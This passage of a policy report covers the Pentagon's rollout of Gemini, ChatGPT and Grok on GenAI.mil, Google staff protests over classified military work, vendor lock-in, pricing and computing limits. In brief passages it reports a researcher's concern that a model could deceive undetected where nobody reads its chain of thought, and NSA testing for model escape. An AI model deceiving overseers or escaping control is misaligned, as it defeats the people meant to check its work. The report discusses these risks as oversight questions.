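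He didn't list Gemini among the models on Maven. He mentioned it only when explaining the danger of relying on one supplier, asking what would have happened if that supplier's model had been "Gemini or some other model that hadn't kept up". The example was hypothetical, but an official would be unlikely to describe the model his department had chosen to replace Claude that way.

The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether by 5 October, about five weeks after the 180-day deadline, according to a BBC report summarised by the Korean news site iNews24. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar had a commercial reason to describe the change as painless,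 but he agreed with Michael and the BBC that the work had moved away from Anthropic.

These accounts seem to conflict with what James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference on 22 September. Harper reported him saying that "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict information even further. Yet ChatGPT and Grok were already running on Maven by then.

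Mazol was probably talking about general access. An intelligence analyst could use ChatGPT inside Maven while a personnel officer on the same secret network had no chatbot. GenAI.mil was still an unclassified service. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when the two models were added on 31 August, the Pentagon announced clearance only at IL5.

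Public evidence up to mid-October shows that Google had an agreement and that some testing had taken place, but not that Gemini was in regular use on a classified network. Google or the Pentagon may have put it into service without announcing it, or may have done so by December. There is even less evidence that staff can build agents there. The captain, for instance, could use her agent to draft training reports on the unclassified network, but the April agreement alone wouldn't let her use it on SIPRNet. The Pentagon would also have to install and authorise Agent Designer there, or a programmer would have to build her a similar tool through the API.

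## Objections from Google's employees

On the day Google signed the April agreement, hundreds of its employees asked it to refuse all classified military work. They hoped to repeat a 2018 protest, after which Google gave up a Pentagon contract.

### Project Maven and the AI principles

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Google supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage, and the results could help the military choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018 and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract, worth a few million dollars, expire in March 2019, and Palantir took over the work.

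Google also published AI principles in 2018 that listed applications it would not pursue. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the main entries. Google would not build weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to do so, or surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind, the Google lab that develops Gemini, and quit over the April agreement.

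Google might have argued that even the wording of its 2018 pledge allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks, because Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone. But according to Turner, the pledge led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, helped write the post announcing the change, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". He has also argued that the world has changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Several companies now have frontier models, and he thinks American ones have a duty to help defend the country, according to *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

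Google now judges military projects case by case. At a staff meeting in January 2026, DeepMind's vice-president for global affairs, Tom Lue, said the test was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to a Business Insider report relayed by Claw Times. Turner objected that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that a company can't talk itself out of it later. He is right that Lue's test commits Google to very little. But a flat ban could stop Google from doing work that Turner himself thought acceptable, such as helping to shoot down missiles aimed at a city.

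### Support for Anthropic

The 2026 protests began in late February, as Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits Anthropic wanted. They urged him to stop any deal that crossed "these basic red lines", according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Turner, who organised the letter, says it gained about 250 signatures within a day or two.

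Dean was a promising person to ask. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he had just posted that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

Staff at Google and OpenAI also published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google had signed by the evening of 26 February. The Next Web later reported about 800 signatories from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

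On 9 March, the day before the agents reached GenAI.mil, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case. Google itself didn't file one, although Microsoft did.

The brief had some effect on the Pentagon, but it did not change Google's policy. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 protest. The signatures reminded them of that, and some in the administration feared that Google might pull out again.

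### The letter to Sundar Pichai

Staff at DeepMind coordinated the letter that employees sent to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 27 April. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, adding that the systems make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They gave autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of the harm they feared, but they wanted Google to reject every classified use, because otherwise harmful ones "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

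A promise in the contract is worth little if Google can't tell when the Pentagon breaks it, and Google can't see requests on a classified network. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the organisers also argued that technical limits wouldn't help, because Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. That left refusal as the only way to "guarantee" that Google had no part in the harm.

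The argument is strong on what Google itself can know, but weaker as a claim that nobody outside the office doing the work can check it. An inspector general or a congressional committee can examine classified programmes, and OpenAI's agreement gives some of its cleared engineers a role. None of these people would see everything, but because they can check some of the work, refusal is one option among several. Refusal also wouldn't protect the people under surveillance, since the Pentagon could use another company's model.

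One organiser asked Google to reject classified work "entirely for now", which suggests that better oversight might have changed some minds. Turner signed the letter even though he didn't think a ban on classified contracts was the right limit. He had spent part of his holidays writing a 25-page alternative, with contract terms and a seven-seat review body that would report to staff every year if management overrode it. Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have refused the deal.

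Turner also worried that deception by the model itself could go unnoticed on classified networks. Developers look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and Turner argued that a secure military data centre would by default have nobody trained to do this. The Pentagon could train its own people, so this problem looks easier to solve than the one about trust.

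### Why the signature counts differ

On 27 April the Financial Times reported more than 560 signatures, Bloomberg more than 580, and AFP more than 600. The Washington Post also reported more than 600, in an article that News India Times reprinted as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

Reports differ on the number of signatories, probably because people were still signing while reporters wrote their articles. The Financial Times reported more than 18 senior signatories, and AFP reported more than 20. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the total number of signatories was around 1,000 by early May (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

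The 600 signatories made up about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Two-fifths of them worked in the AI division, so that percentage understates the protest there. About a third of all signatories withheld their names. One person involved claimed there was "almost total consensus" at DeepMind against the work, but a petition can't establish that because it doesn't count people who disagreed or didn't care.

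### Management's reply

Google signed the agreement that afternoon. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, answered the protest in a memo the next day. He wrote that democracies would "benefit from responsible technologies" if Google kept working with governments, including on national security, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google also told staff in a memo, probably the same one, that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to.

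A reasonable argument for working with the Pentagon is that it will use AI whatever Google does, and that a company that takes part can influence how, while one that refuses leaves the work to competitors who may care less. Hassabis takes a similar view of his own position. According to Turner, he prefers to be involved in decisions and doubts that a formal governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

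Turner replied that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency, and that Hassabis's involvement had not produced a single binding limit. Judging by the reported terms, Turner is right about the lack of binding limits. Engagement may still have achieved a little, because the contract reportedly includes, in a weak form, the wording Google proposed on surveillance and weapons.

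Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting "only API access". Google could check each request if it went to Google, but Turner guessed that Google instead installs servers inside the government's own isolated network. If so, "API access" describes how software reaches the model, not who supervises its use.

The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune complained that the memo hadn't explicitly acknowledged the agreement and that many colleagues didn't know about it. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat.

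### The drone-swarm contest

That winter, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. A commander might say "left", and the software would turn the word into instructions for the drones. The Pentagon said the winning system would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such drones, according to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.

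Google's proposal was among those selected, but on 11 February the company told the government it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". Both reasons may have played a part.

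Google withdrew about two weeks before the first of the 2026 letters and nearly 11 weeks before the one to Pichai, so those letters can't have caused the withdrawal. Some coverage got the timing wrong. SlashGear wrote that Google withdrew after hundreds of researchers had signed an open letter. Bloomberg reported the withdrawal on 28 April, the day Google confirmed the classified agreement, and a headline in The Next Web put both decisions on that day.

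The two decisions suggest that Google will sell the Pentagon a general model but won't build something designed for a weapon. This distinction makes some sense, because an engineer who writes drone-control software knows what it is for, whereas the same Gemini model can summarise a meeting or help plan an attack. Companies that sell laptops to the armed forces make a similar distinction.

But the line restricts what Google's engineers build much more than it restricts what Gemini does. With API access, a military programmer could send Gemini a commander's transcribed order and ask it to write the instructions for the drones. That project would never go through Google's ethics review. Turner made the general point that a company can't weigh benefits against harms without knowing how the customer will use the model.

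Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also entered the contest while arguing with the Pentagon over its usage limits. The entry may have been consistent with those limits, since a person giving spoken orders might provide the human oversight that Anthropic required. Anthropic was willing to work on a particular weapon but refused to sell a general model without limits, while Google did nearly the reverse.

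### Why the 2018 protest worked and the 2026 one had not

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks staff have lost leverage because layoffs have made them more cautious and companies hope that AI will replace some engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

Closed channels could explain why the 2026 letter attracted at most 1,000 signatures, against 4,000 in 2018, when the company was smaller. Fear of layoffs explains less, because although it may have discouraged ordinary engineers, top AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and several left Google for rival labs in 2026. Turner's plan relied on top researchers being able to leave. He thought Google could ignore the resignations of 100 engineers but not Dean's, and he tried to persuade Dean to put pressure on Pichai.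 He found no sign that Dean threatened to leave, so nobody knows whether such a threat would have worked.

A bigger difference is that refusing was riskier for Google in 2026. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and the government didn't punish it. By April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits, and Google had far more government business to lose. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted lawful-use terms, so the Pentagon could also have managed without Google.

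But the threat can't be the whole explanation, because Google dropped its pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Google and three other companies had already won shares of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. Google's leaders had decided to do more military work well before April, and the threat probably just made them less willing to reconsider.

The two decisions also differed in that Google declined to renew the Maven contract in 2018, which is easier than cancelling an agreement signed the same day. A closer comparison will be possible when the current contract comes up for renewal.

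### Objections to the unclassified agents

Google employees don't seem to have organised a protest specifically against the agents that were added to GenAI.mil in March. The letter to Pichai was about classified work, and its main argument, about secrecy, applies less to a network where the Pentagon has said publicly what staff use the tools for. Protests are also harder to organise against uses such as summarising meetings than against weapons.

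Two employees raised concerns that apply to the agents. On 26 February, Turner told colleagues about reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for its unclassified Pentagon work and removed some restrictions on the model. If so, when the agents arrived in March, the Pentagon already had the permission that later caused the April protest, and hardly anyone had objected. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, told Bloomberg in April that agents were "particularly concerning" because they can act so independently. She was talking about the negotiations over classified work, but agents can act just as independently on unclassified networks.

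### Resignations from June to October

Opposition after the spring mostly took the form of resignations. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced in June that he was leaving and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that he had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". Turner published his account on 15 July. Some of DeepMind's British staff were also trying to unionise and cited the Pentagon deal as a reason, according to an opinion article, *Why DeepMind workers are right to unionize over Pentagon AI*.

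Dean left in August to found a start-up with three colleagues, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the agreement.

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. According to a summary by the Chinese site Guancha, Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its models. Liguori left later that month. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and she objected to Google's contracts with both Israel and the Pentagon, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In her farewell letter she called the race to deploy agents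 in today's society "a terrible idea", though she didn't mention the ones on GenAI.mil.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles. It also said staff have safe ways to raise concerns and that it forbids retaliation. Liguori said colleagues were afraid to speak.

At least four people have publicly given the Pentagon agreement as a reason for leaving, compared with at least 12 resignations over Maven. The BBC spoke to others who had left or were preparing to, so the true number is probably higher. By early December Google had not announced any change to the agreement or restored its 2018 pledge.

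## ChatGPT, Grok, cost and computing capacity

Google was the only supplier on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, both cleared for controlled unclassified information at IL5.

### From one supplier to three

When the platform opened in December 2025, officials said that models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would soon follow. The dispute over usage limits kept Anthropic's models out, and those from OpenAI and xAI arrived much later than planned.

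The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI that December and announced it in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January, Hegseth said Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, but the launch took seven months longer. OpenAI announced its plans for ChatGPT on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, it expected to be ready in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026).

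Security testing took up much of that time. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find the computing resources, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape.

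Gemini had reached the platform much faster. Joshua Marcuse of Google wrote for CNAS that GenAI.mil opened 54 days after the launch order, whereas ChatGPT took more than 200 days from OpenAI's announcement. The comparison probably makes Google look faster than it was, because its cloud may have passed much of the security review before the order came. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have explained why Grok took even longer.

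### What the new models offer

ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, has chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, and the Department of War promised more features later. A custom GPT is roughly OpenAI's equivalent of a simple agent. The user writes instructions for it, attaches files and can then reuse it.

Grok has three reasoning modes called Fast, Expert and Auto. Expert presumably spends longer on a problem, and Auto presumably chooses between the other two. Grok also has persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", which the Department of War described as a way to capture an organisation's knowledge.

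Some of this overlaps with Gemini, since staff could already save reusable instructions in Agent Designer. Projects may be the most useful addition. Silas Schaeffer found in the spring that GenAI.mil kept no memory between chats, so a project holding the captain's template and earlier reports could save her from uploading them for every exercise.

The Pentagon hasn't published a comparison of the three products' accuracy, so staff rely on their own impressions. One defense official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". An unnamed OpenAI official suggested that logisticians might use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Officials from both the Pentagon and OpenAI said they didn't want staff to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

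Staff can also compare answers. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Air Force's Personnel Center described the three models as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". If the captain gave all three her files and their answers differed on why the fuel point opened late, she would know to check the radio log. Matching answers would be less informative, because all three models might have relied on the same misleading note about the convoy.

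### Moving an agent to another supplier

The Pentagon didn't say in its August releases whether Agent Designer works with the new models. There seems to be no public description of a way to move a finished agent from Gemini to ChatGPT or Grok on GenAI.mil, so staff would probably have to rebuild it.

To move her after-action agent to ChatGPT, the captain can copy the instructions into a custom GPT in a few minutes and upload the template and the two sample reports again. If she had split the work between subagents, she might have to merge their instructions into one set.

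Other parts of an agent are harder to move. Gemini Enterprise was the first of the Pentagon's AI platforms to be connected to GAMECHANGER's policy documents, so an agent that uses them might lose access on another platform. Its user would also have to share the new version with colleagues and set up any schedule again.

She would also lose the evidence that the agent works. Gemini sometimes guessed when it was told to write "no record", and ChatGPT might guess less often or more often. She could infer little about ChatGPT from her trials with Gemini, so she would have to repeat them.

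This is supplier lock-in, where a customer stays with a product because leaving would take too much money or work, even if a better one is available. Moving one agent takes little work. But if a tenth of the half a million agents were worth keeping, and each took two hours to rebuild and test, the job would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 48 people.

With Grok added, a new user can choose among three suppliers, and the Pentagon can negotiate with each knowing that it has alternatives. Neither helps much with agents that staff have already built, so the Department of War's description of Grok's arrival as "eliminating vendor lock" is too strong. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by asking builders of widely used agents to keep their instructions, source files and test cases outside any supplier's product. An officer could then run the same tests on all three models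 and switch if another did better.

### Contract ceilings and actual spending

OpenAI won a Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Google, Anthropic and xAI won similar ones in July. The total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option in all four, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

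A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money it has legally committed to pay, and spending is what it has paid out. When the Pentagon signed Google's agreement, it obligated only $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's public contract record *HQ08832590013*, last updated in August 2025.

OpenAI's agreement also started at just under $2 million. By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended it by a year, to June 2027, but its potential value had risen by only one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. OpenAI had agreed to supply classified networks about a month earlier.

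The Pentagon may have spent more on AI from the two companies than these records show. Google's record predates both GenAI.mil and the company's agreement for classified networks, and such databases can be out of date. The agreements are also for prototypes, so the Pentagon may pay for GenAI.mil through another contract.

### The 47-cent price

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offers Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency. GSA (2025) announced the price in August 2025, and the package included the ability for staff to build their own agents. The announced end dates have varied, but GSA's latest price list, *Buy SI*, gives February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's current term for AI.)

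| Product | Government-wide price | Available until |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off a price based on use | December 2028 |

All federal agencies are eligible, but neither Google nor the Pentagon appears to have confirmed that GenAI.mil uses this offer. The Pentagon may pay more for a version that meets its security requirements. It is also unclear whether GSA's offers cover ChatGPT Mil and the Pentagon's Grok, which are special versions of the products on GSA's list.

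The 47-cent price is promotional, since it can't cover Google's cost of serving 1.7 million people. Carahsoft, which resells the product, explains in its leaflet *Google Cloud Gemini for Government Promotional Offer for U.S. Federal* that agencies can add users free during the promotion but must then renew at a per-user price.

The cost would therefore depend on who counts as a user. At a hypothetical $10 a month each, licences would cost $204 million a year for all 1.7 million people who had tried GenAI.mil by September, but $60 million for only the half a million who used it almost daily. The Pentagon's threats to leave would also be less convincing in negotiations because its staff had already built half a million agents with Google's tool.

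In September 2026 GSA announced that from 1 October agencies could buy ChatGPT by the token, with no access fee or minimum order. A token is a word or part of a word, and suppliers use tokens to measure how much text a model reads and writes. An agency that pays by the token is charged each time an agent runs, so an agent that produces a report every morning adds to the bill even if nobody reads the report, which it would not do under a flat fee. GSA warns agencies that usage costs "can grow quickly" and advises them to set limits.

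The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, includes "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform", according to GovCIO's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*. The request doesn't seem to include a separate public figure for the platform, so outsiders don't know what the Pentagon has paid Google for GenAI.mil, what the agents cost to run, or what either will cost after February.

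### Why agents need more computing

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to a model, meaning one round of reading and writing. An agent may need a call for each step, and each time the model may have to read the instructions and files again, along with the results so far.

If the captain's instructions and files come to 20,000 tokens, a chatbot that reads them once and writes a 1,000-token answer uses 21,000 tokens. Her five-step agent uses 115,000, more than five times as many, because at each step it reads the instructions and files again, rereads its earlier results and writes another 1,000 tokens. Software can reduce the cost by storing text the model has already processed, but subagents and repeated attempts can increase it.

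If the captain did the same five steps herself in one long chat, she would use about as many tokens as the agent. But she would have to type five requests and read five answers, which limits how often she would do it. An agent removes that limit, and a scheduled agent can run without anyone prompting it.

In May 2026 the Army's chief information officer offered staff unlimited tokens on Ask Sage, a platform separate from GenAI.mil. The supply ran out by mid-June and the Army brought back limits, according to an internal email quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* (2026). It was unclear whether the Army would renew the supply after 1 October. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) mentions an allowance of around 200,000 tokens per employee per month, which is not enough for two of the captain's reports.

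Suhy (2026) argued in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* that the Pentagon should decide how to allocate tokens before it buys them. He is the technology chief of a contractor, but the Army's experience supports his argument. Under a fixed allowance, however, an officer who runs out of tokens near the end of the month might skip the second run that would have exposed a mistake.

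### Stanley's capacity warning

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was already calling computing a "bottleneck" in May. He said that agents and similar automated processes in Maven had used 894 million tokens a day during the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. The Pentagon hasn't published an equivalent figure for GenAI.mil. But if the platform's 180,000 weekly agent sessions in April had used an average of 35,000 tokens each, they would have needed about 900 million a day, so office paperwork could plausibly use as much computing as those wartime processes did.

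He was blunter at a conference on 22 September. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said, Harper reported. "We don't have the capacity." He said the whole industry had the same problem. He proposed using models of the right size for each task to reduce the cost of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model.

The captain's agent, for example, could use a small model to copy times from the radio log and a large one to work out why the fuel point opened late. This is sensible, but a small model may make more mistakes. If each of the five steps were right 96% of the time instead of 98%, the share of correct reports would fall from about 90% to 82%. Staff would spend more time checking, and might use up the tokens they had saved by running the agent again. The Pentagon would need to test smaller models on particular tasks to know where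 they are good enough.

The Pentagon also wants to build more computing capacity. It requested close to $30 billion for fiscal 2027 for an initiative called AI Arsenal, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Stanley told Congress the initiative would include national centres of at least 100 megawatts to train models on classified data, regional centres of at least 10 megawatts, and movable units of up to one megawatt for troops in the field. Little of this seems intended for office agents, though it could help them indirectly if it moved other work off the commercial chips they use.

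A $4.2 billion request for the Pentagon's own AI infrastructure depended entirely on Congress passing a separate spending bill, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. Emil Michael also worried that electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres could slow construction.

Marcuse proposed in his CNAS essay that the Pentagon save money by finding secure ways to use ordinary commercial data centres. He argued that government-only ones could never meet the demand. Google would benefit, since it sells that kind of computing. Michael said that secret and top secret work needs a specialised cloud isolated from other systems. His objection doesn't apply to GenAI.mil, where the work is unclassified, but the Pentagon would still have to relax the IL5 rule on physically separate equipment or find another way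 to meet it.

No usage limits, outages or new charges on GenAI.mil seem to have become public between Stanley's September warning and early December.
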